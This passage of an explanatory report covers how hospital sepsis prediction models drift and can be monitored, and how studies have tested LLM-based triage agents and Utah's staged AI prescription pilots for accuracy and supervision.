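The logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so they don't explain its decline. Some of that loss may come from the sepsis label. Sepsis-3 depends on a culture, and staff took fewer cultures during patients' first ten hours in intensive care, so the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's recent mergers might have changed its patients and practices.

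These results show that drift depends on the type of model and its inputs, but they come from replicas in intensive care, so they don't establish how fast Epic's own model drifted. The network that used only vital signs and age lost just 0.016 in a decade, probably because hospitals measured heart rate in much the same way throughout.

In *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, Halamka and Cerrato quote Nigam Shah of Stanford, who would like models to come with a known rate of decay and a retraining schedule. That would suit a slow decline like the logistic regression's. But the neural network lost most of its accuracy around a single change in record-keeping, and a hospital could have prepared for that only if it knew the change was coming.

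COVID-19 brought a much faster shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from version 1 at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

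Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which reduced the number of healthier patients, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining patients would have given an alert rate of 14%.

The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis during the pandemic. This account may be right, and Singh, who co-wrote the letter, chaired the committee that decided on the pause. But the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. The alerts may have identified severe illness reasonably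 well and still been a nuisance, because they pointed staff toward a treatment for bacterial infection.

Not every model reacted this way. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues (2024) studied several clinical risk models and found neither a loss of performance nor a surge in alerts during the pandemic. The study's contact address belongs to Dedalus, a health software company, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

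Drift and successful treatment can both lower a model's PPV, so a hospital that sees PPV fall from 30% to 21% cannot tell from that figure alone whether the model has got worse or staff are using it better.

### Ways to monitor a live model

Many hospitals don't monitor their models closely enough to face this problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

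Monitoring is hard partly because labels cost money and arrive late, sometimes only after the patient has gone home.

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart of alerts or inputs | Some analyst time | A loss of accuracy that leaves the chart's numbers unchanged |
| Control chart of accuracy | Labels for many patients | The difference between a worse model and a better response |
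| Early surrogate outcome | Little beyond the chart itself | Changes that affect only the later outcome |
| Silent running | A delay before patients can benefit | Anything that changes once alerts are live |
| Random withholding of alerts | Harm to patients whom an alert would have helped | Modest changes, unless many patients go without alerts |
| Sampled chart review | Doctors' time | Events that treatment prevented |

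A control chart plots a number over time, with limits marking its normal range. The method comes from factories. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) describe how hospitals could adapt it. Charts of a model's inputs or alerts need no labels, so they can give a warning within days.

The COVID-19 figures show how this could have worked, using the eight weeks before the first case as the baseline and setting limits three standard deviations from the average. A chart of the share of patients with alerts would have crossed its upper limit in the second week of the pandemic, at 10.6%. A chart of the number of alerts would have stayed just inside its limit until the fourth week, because the number of patients in the hospitals was falling. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. A chart for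 one hospital would be noisier than these charts for 24, but the committee could still have learned something from it before hearing from the nurses.

Staff reports are also lopsided, because nurses notice when a model interrupts them too often, but nobody notices an alert that fails to appear. If drift had made the Michigan model issue too few alerts, staff might not have complained at all.

Charts of accuracy are harder to trust once staff act on the alerts. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Clinicians could respond by booking an early follow-up appointment. After 500 patients, the researchers changed the true risks and measured how long different charts took to raise an alarm. A simple chart that ignored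 the effect of the appointments was the fastest when risks changed for everyone, partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went live, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

The charts that adjusted for treatment did better, but some of them need untreated patients for comparison. If a model is accurate and doctors trust it, nearly every flagged patient gets treatment and there is almost nobody to compare them with. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that tracking only untreated patients can increase false alarms. Flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat probably looked well, so the model will seem less accurate than it is.

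A surrogate outcome shortens the wait for labels. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest that a hospital using a model of 30-day survival could track how well the model predicts survival to day five, as an early warning of problems. This suits slow outcomes better than sepsis, where the obvious early signs are orders for lactate tests, cultures and antibiotics. A live alert can prompt all of these orders, so the surrogate would have the same bias as the label.

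Running a model silently avoids the problem entirely, but only before its alerts go live. After that, a hospital can still run a second model silently beside the live one, as the four health systems did with version 1. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the live model can change what happens to the patients it flags. It loses correct predictions when its alerts prevent events and gains some when they lead to new sepsis labels.

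Randomly withholding alerts is the best method statistically, according to Feng, Phillips and colleagues, because patients whose alerts stay hidden show what would have happened without them. If the invented hospital hides the alert for 100 of its 1,000 flagged patients, about 30 of those 100 will deteriorate, and the estimated PPV will be 30% with a margin of error of nine points. But nine of those 30 patients would have stayed well if someone had seen the alert. To narrow the margin to three points, the hospital would have to hide about 900 alerts and accept 81 preventable deteriorations.

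Finding out whether alerts change outcomes at all can take fewer patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula for the minimum number in each group. With event rates *a* and *b* and the usual 5% significance level, it is:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

For rates of 30% and 21%, the formula gives about 180 patients in each group, with and without alerts. For rates of 10% and 9%, it gives about 6,600 in each. These numbers are optimistic, because a study of that size would detect a real difference only about half the time. The formula also assumes that the prediction has the same effect on every patient.

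Randomization also does not always lead to earlier detection of drift. In the readmission simulation, it sped up detection when the change affected patients who received a follow-up appointment, because randomization put more patients in that group, but it slowed detection when the change affected patients without one.

The ethical objection to randomly withholding alerts grows as the evidence that they help improves. At MetroHealth, Tarabichi felt after five months that withholding them was no longer right. Ansari and colleagues make a similar point about tools that have become part of standard care. But the objection is weakest just after a hospital installs or retrains a model, when nobody yet knows whether the new version helps. Withholding alerts at random for a few weeks then would be easier to justify than doing so a year later, and the hospital would learn more from it.

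Reviewing a sample of charts works best for checking labels that result from the alerts themselves. A doctor who reads the whole record can often judge whether a patient who received antibiotics really had an infection, though doctors will disagree about some cases. Reviewers should not know the model's prediction, since it could sway them, but it is hard to hide if the notes mention the alert.

Reviewing flagged patients takes a manageable amount of work. With a PPV of 13%, as at Michigan under version 2, a review of 100 charts would estimate the PPV with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Finding missed cases takes much more work. The Michigan figures imply that about 2% of unflagged patients had sepsis, so a doctor would have to read 1,000 of their charts to find about 20 cases, which would take 250 hours at 15 minutes a chart. A hospital can reduce the work by sampling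 more heavily from patients whose scores fell just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Reviewers cannot tell from patient records which events treatment prevented. They can see that a patient received fluids at noon and was well by evening, but not whether she would have been well without them.

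## What does this history imply for letting AI agents triage patients?

The sepsis models' history gives hospitals good reason to test a triage agent on their own patients before relying on it, and for now to have a clinician review any decision to send someone home. It is a poor guide to how accurate triage agents are, because they work so differently from the sepsis models. Direct tests of language models are more useful for that, and suggest that the models recognize textbook emergencies well but often underestimate the danger to a patient when it is less obvious. AI alone decided what happened to a real patient in almost none of these tests.

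### What an agent takes over

A sepsis score adds a warning to care that is already under way, while a triage agent, a program built on a large language model, takes over part of the care. It asks the patient about symptoms, uses the answers to choose its next question, assigns a level of urgency and tells the patient what to do. Many emergency departments rate urgency with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 for patients who need lifesaving treatment immediately to 5 for those who need little more than an examination. An agent that talks to people at home may tell them to call an ambulance, see a doctor this week or stay home.

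The 70-year-old woman with a cough and a fever at first scored too low for an alert. That did little harm, because nurses kept measuring her and her score soon rose. If she had instead described her symptoms from home to an AI agent that told her to rest, nobody would have taken those later measurements. Staff and software can correct a mistakenly low score while the patient is in the hospital, but telling someone to recover at home also cuts off the information that would show the advice was wrong.

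That makes under-triage the more dangerous error for an agent. Over-triage, or assigning too much urgency, also does harm because it fills emergency departments with people who don't need to be there and makes everyone else wait longer.

### Scripted cases

The best-known test is of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues spent three days entering cases written by clinicians into the tool, which was running on gpt-5-mini in its "thinking" mode. They entered each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. They reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

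That figure comes from 64 answers about two illnesses. The researchers also tested four more obvious emergencies, which the 52% leaves out.

| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (acid buildup from lack of insulin) | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

The rate across all six emergencies is 17%, but the asthma result is still worrying. The tool usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences, even when test results pointed to impending respiratory failure. In the diabetes case, all five errors occurred when the prompt included laboratory results. Some of those answers named the right diagnosis but played it down because other values looked normal.

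The tool also made the opposite mistake, advising a doctor's visit in 65% of its answers about cases that needed only monitoring at home.

According to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and said that it continuously updates the model. The first point has some merit, because the prompt told the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first. The test therefore left out the questioning that distinguishes an agent from a score.

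In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same asthma and diabetes cases. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter | 17% |
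| Message in a patient's style | One letter | 21% |
| Message in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |

Making the conversation more natural did not lower the measured under-triage rate. But every "under-triaged" free-text answer told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which was scored as less than an emergency. That advice might be adequate in the morning but dangerous at nine in the evening, when the only doctor available is in the emergency department. Many free-text answers also told patients to seek help faster depending on something they had to check or report, and a single-message test cannot include that next step.

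The effect was reversed in a separate experiment with a different asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. The two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's test results apply to a product built on it, and has to test the product itself with the wording and buttons that patients will use.

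Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports how the chatbots triaged 112 written cases. They under-triaged an emergency 23 times and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in 96% of all their rated answers, so a hospital could not use those ratings to pick out the cases that need a human.

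### Records of real patients

Real cases are messier than scripted ones. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. The best got 72% of 233 synthetic cases right but matched the reference answer in only 56% of 10,000 cases from real users. The comparison is rough because the reference answers for the real cases came from an existing triage algorithm, which also makes mistakes.

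*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on under-triage. The researchers ran two patient-facing tools on the records of 10,030 emergency visits. One was a language model with written instructions, and the other combined such a model with fixed rules.

| | Prompted model | Model with added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ESI level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
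| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Under-triage among level 1 patients | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Under-triage for acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |

The prompted model underrated two-thirds of the most urgent (level 1) patients, but nearly all of those errors were by one level, and level 2 patients should still be seen quickly. The tool with added rules was more dangerous because it put 45% of level 1 patients at level 3 or lower, where they might sit in a waiting room.

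The added rules made the tool more consistent. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times each, and the tool gave each case the same urgency every time, while the prompted model gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. The tool still performed worse than the prompted model, so a hospital should not take repeatable output as a sign of accuracy.

A larger study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared seven language models on 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, agreeing with the physicians' ESI level in 61.7% of cases. GPT-5 Instant did poorly on every measure.

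Both studies treated the hospital's recorded urgency as the correct answer. If a nurse underrated a patient's urgency and the model did not, the model was marked wrong. Such tests can measure how often a model departs from current practice, but they can't show that it is better.

Language models look stronger when the task is diagnosis. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 76 emergency patients, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Using only what was known at triage, the model listed the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for physicians. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". But a model can identify an illness and still misjudge how long the patient can wait, as when ChatGPT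 Health recognized diabetic ketoacidosis but advised waiting a day or two.

All of these tests have a weakness similar to label leakage in the sepsis models. A finished record contains the answers to questions that a nurse or doctor thought to ask. If a patient with a headache mentions a stiff neck only because the nurse asked about it, a model that reads the record benefits from the nurse's judgment. Fraile Navarro and colleagues make the same point about scripted cases, whose writers have already chosen which facts matter.

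Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tried to remove this advantage. They showed six models a conversation between a nurse and a patient in stages, and at five points measured how much probability each model gave to the correct urgency level. That probability fell as the models saw more of the conversation, when it should have risen. The models picked out relevant details from the later answers but failed to use them. A language model wrote most of the 475 conversations, so the study needs repeating with recordings of real ones. Even so, the result is a reason not to approve an agent on the basis of tests that use completed records.

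### Live use

The live studies are more encouraging, mostly because a person stayed in charge. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advised triage nurses, who still made each decision. With the tool, the nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

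*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes Google's test of a conversational agent called AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took their histories and suggested diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinicians. The study tested an agent's questioning on real patients at fairly low risk, because every patient already had an appointment that AMIE could not cancel.

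Symptom checkers come closer to acting alone, since people use them at home. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* that one such tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health care. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* gives under-triage rates from 2% to 17%, though the lowest rate may reflect a stricter definition. None of the studies it reviewed reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for such events.

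### Which lessons carry over from sepsis

The argument from sepsis models to triage agents is roughly that hospitals trusted a vendor's figures for years before anyone discovered how many patients the model missed, and that the same mistake with agents would hurt more people because they will do more than the model did, with less supervision. This argument rests on at least three premises, some stronger than others.

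Clinicians limited the harm the sepsis model could do. In the 2021 Michigan study, doctors promptly treated about 60% of the septic patients whom the model missed. If treatment had depended on the model alone, all of those patients would have waited, instead of about 40%.

Software can weaken that protection even while clinicians are present. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman in a Nevada emergency department who had very low blood pressure when a sepsis alert went off. The charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had seen the patient's dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys might not cope with the fluid. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

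Hart could object because he had looked at the patient. A clinician who reviews an agent's work by reading its summary is in a weaker position, since the summary covers only what the agent asked about. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at Berkeley, told Scientific American that records omit important information, such as how patients walk and answer questions. Reading the agent's verdict first may also incline a reviewer to agree with it. To keep the check independent, somebody has to assess at least some patients before seeing the agent's conclusion.

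This premise is much stronger for some agents than for others. If an agent in an emergency department rates a patient too low, she waits longer, but a nurse may notice her getting worse and a doctor will eventually see her. If an agent wrongly tells someone at home to stay there, only the patient or a relative is left to notice the error.

The second premise is that these errors would be hard to find afterward. Septic patients whom the Epic model missed stayed in the hospital, so the Michigan researchers could count them from laboratory results and treatment records. The hospital has few or no such records for a patient who was never admitted.

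Suppose an agent tells 10,000 people to stay home and is wrong about 50 of them. A day later, 20 of the 50 come to the hospital's emergency department, 20 go somewhere else, and 10 get seriously ill without seeking care at all. The hospital would count 20 errors, a rate of 0.2%, when the true rate is 0.5%. The measured rate would be even lower in a city with many competing hospitals, because more of the patients the agent wrongly kept home would go to one of the others.

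Existing research already has this gap. In one study covered by the primary care review, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies had no recorded emergency department visit within 48 hours. They may have recovered, gone to a hospital outside the study or ignored the advice, and each explanation would mean something different for the tool's accuracy.

Hospitals can close part of the gap by calling a random sample of patients two days after triage and by checking records from other hospitals and death registries. Calls alone are not enough, because a patient who doesn't answer may be in intensive care. Clinical trials do this kind of follow-up routinely, so the gap is a reason to fund it rather than to assume the errors can't be found.

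The third premise is that agents change too quickly for validation to keep up. The ChatGPT Health test used gpt-5-mini in January 2026. By October, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. A study that takes 20 months to publish, as the first Michigan study did, will describe a product that patients no longer use.

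OpenAI's remark about continuous updates is similar to Epic's complaint that researchers had mostly tested its first-generation models. Both companies have a point, but a vendor that dismisses an earlier version's bad results as outdated can't consistently advertise that version's good results, which are just as outdated.

The third premise is also the easiest to fix. A hospital can insist on a version that doesn't change, and refuse any update until it has passed the same test as the version in use. A hospital that checks its own system also doesn't have to wait for a journal to publish the results.

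### What is easier to check in an agent

Testing is much faster for language models than it was for the first sepsis models. Bontrup collected 163,728 assessments from 16 models, and a hospital can run every new version on a stored set of cases before any patient is affected. The software can also save the whole conversation, which gives a reviewer far more information than a sepsis score of 3 did, including which question the agent failed to ask.

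Silent running works less well for triage agents than it did for sepsis scores. A sepsis model running silently gets exactly the same data as it would in live use, but an agent silently reading a nurse's conversation with a patient gets only the answers to the nurse's questions. The hospital learns whether the agent judges those answers well, but not whether it would have asked the right questions itself. That matters because the two clinicians who scored both tools for Heerschap and colleagues rated question sufficiency lowest for each. A fuller test has to let the agent talk to patients, as AMIE did, with a nurse or doctor assessing every patient regardless of what the agent concludes.

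AI might also make chart review cheaper, which would remove one of the main obstacles to local testing. The evidence so far only partly supports this. Heerschap and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score the two triage tools on the same scales as the clinicians. Like the clinicians, it rated the prompted model better overall, but its scores for individual cases were only weakly related to theirs, with an average correlation of about 0.19. The correlation was weak partly because the clinicians gave the better tool an average of 5.75 out of 6, so their scores hardly varied and small disagreements were enough to obscure the relationship.

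Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined more closely what AI reviewers get wrong. They used two models to classify free-text advice, and the models disagreed on 11.5% of the answers. A doctor then labeled 24 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, without seeing the models' labels. In a second look at 15 of the disputed answers, the doctor agreed with at least one model every time about what the advice literally was. But the doctor's own view of what was appropriate fell within the official answer for only six of the 15.

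AI reviewers can probably read thousands of transcripts and sort them by what the agent recommended, which would save doctors a lot of time. But they can't yet replace a doctor's judgment of whether the recommendation was safe. An AI reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both use the same underlying model.

### What a clean record proves

How many cases does a clinician need to check before trusting an agent? If the agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

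p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500, as high as 0.6%. A single error among the 500 would raise that limit to about 0.95%.

In one study from the primary care review, researchers individually checked 21 critical assessments and found that none had compromised patient safety. With only 21 cases, the same formula shows that the true rate of assessments that compromise safety could still be as high as 13%.

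The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, the limit after 500 cases rises to 0.75%. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and typical of future patients. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct answers on obvious emergencies do not count as 128 independent cases, because they came from eight case descriptions with 16 variants each. The count also applies to only one version of the agent, so strictly speaking it restarts at zero after an update.

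For triage, the bigger problem is that emergencies are rare among people who consult a symptom checker. If 2% of an agent's users had an emergency, a review of ordinary cases would contain very few patients whose urgency the agent could dangerously underestimate.

| Cases reviewed, no misses found | Upper limit on misses among all users | Emergencies in the sample | Upper limit on the share of emergencies missed |
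|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2 | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 10 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 200 | 1.5% |

An agent that passed 500 reviews without a miss might therefore still miss a quarter of emergencies. A hospital can make better use of its reviewers by also testing the agent on several hundred past emergencies. If the agent missed none of 500, the upper limit on its miss rate for emergencies would be 0.6%, although it would again benefit from questions that other people had asked.

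### The Utah pilots

Utah is applying a staged version of this idea to prescriptions. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

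If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3%. If the first 500 contain none, it is probably below 0.6%. But patients receive prescriptions 101 to 500 before a doctor reviews them. At an error rate of 3%, about 12 of those 400 patients would get the wrong treatment before it was corrected.

That seems a reasonable risk for acne. The pilot covers only topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A patient given the wrong cream may get irritated skin or lose a few weeks, and can usually stop using it. Some errors are more serious, because some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. Triage is much riskier. If an agent told twelve people with serious infections to stay home, they could not wait for a doctor to review the week's charts.

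The pilot's terms also address some of the problems that delayed testing of the sepsis models. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and makes the company responsible for monitoring the system. The company may not disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's output, and it may share data with outside auditors vetted by the state.

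Results so far from an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, show why it isn't safe to assume a clean record. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They therefore disagreed with roughly one in 11. A disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous error, but with this many, the 3/n formula no longer applies, and someone has to judge how serious each one was. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

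Accounts of that pilot's stages differ, and the difference affects how much the stages prove. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes live review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. Review by drug class is the safer design, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure pills are weak evidence of how well the system renews antidepressants. A triage agent would similarly need separate counts for chest pain, headaches and fevers. Heerschap and colleagues' better tool under-triaged acute neurological complaints at twice its overall rate.

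### The case for delegating

Patients also come to harm when they wait for a human. US emergency departments had 155.4 million visits in 2022, up from 145.6 million in 2016, and Heerschap and colleagues cite research linking crowding to higher mortality. Crowding also slows triage. Some patients leave before anyone has assessed them, and the hospital often knows as little about what happens to them as it would about patients an agent had sent home.

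*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that the accuracy of human triage varies with a clinician's experience and workload, and that even trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients. An agent doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift, and it can talk to 50 patients at once. When the alternative is a three-hour queue, that capacity may matter more than a small advantage in accuracy.

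Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI, machine learning and telehealth in triage. In four studies of adult emergency patients, the models' pooled AUROC for critical illness or deterioration was 0.87. From such results, the researchers projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, with 45 to 120 more false alarms. Three or four extra false alarms for each additional critically ill patient found would be an excellent trade-off. But this is only a projection, and it draws on studies that seldom included external validation. The same lack of validation allowed the first sepsis model to spread.

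The review also found that remote triage reduced the time to a clinical assessment by 15% to 40%. That supports the value of faster first contact, whether a person or an AI agent provides it.

Critics of AI agents should therefore compare them with the triage patients actually get. A hospital could put a few hundred nurse decisions through the same blinded review as the agent's, with the same follow-up calls. If the nurses missed 10% of emergencies, holding out for an agent that misses fewer than 1% would lead to avoidable deaths.

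### Three ways to supervise an agent

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 patients a month and wrongly reassures 50 of them. A clinician needs six minutes to review a case and spots 80% of the errors. Suppose also that the hospital can identify the clearest half of its cases, and that only five of the 50 errors fall in that half.

| Arrangement | Clinician hours per month | Errors not caught in time |
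|---|---|---|
| Clinician reviews every case before the patient acts on the advice | 1,000 | 10 |
| Clinician reviews a random 5% afterward | 50 | 50 |
| Agent decides the clearest half alone, clinician reviews the rest first | 500 | 14 |

Full review is the safest option, but it takes about six full-time clinicians and may save little compared with having nurses do the triage. Its safety advantage may also shrink over time, because a reviewer who sees 199 correct decisions for every wrong one will find it hard to stay alert. If the share of errors spotted fell from 80% to 50%, 25 errors would get through. The hospital could check whether reviewers are still alert by slipping in a few cases with known mistakes.

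Reviewing a sample of cases takes little work, but it catches almost no errors in time to help the patient. In this example, it would find two of the 50 errors, after the patients had gone home. It is useful for noticing that something has changed. If an update quadrupled the error rate, the monthly sample would include about eight errors instead of two, but by then about 200 patients would have been falsely reassured. That delay is tolerable when a patient wants acne cream, but triage has to identify a possible stroke immediately.

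The mixed arrangement halves the work of full review and lets through only four more errors, so it looks like the best of the three for triage. That depends on whether the "clear" half really is clear. Bontrup's results suggest that such a group exists, since the best model could decide for or against an emergency for about half of users at a 5% error margin. But one wrong decision in 20 is far too many when it can keep a seriously ill person at home. A stricter margin would make the group smaller. Bontrup concludes that these models should shorten symptom assessments without replacing existing triage systems.

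The chatbots' uniform confidence in the psychiatric cases is a reason not to let an agent decide for itself which cases are easy. A hospital could set the limits in advance by age, complaint and medical history, so that a healthy 25-year-old with a sore throat might qualify for triage by the agent but a 70-year-old with a fever would not. The hospital could also let the agent raise a patient's urgency on its own but require a clinician's approval to lower it. That rule would probably cause many unnecessary visits, judging by ChatGPT Health's record on minor cases.
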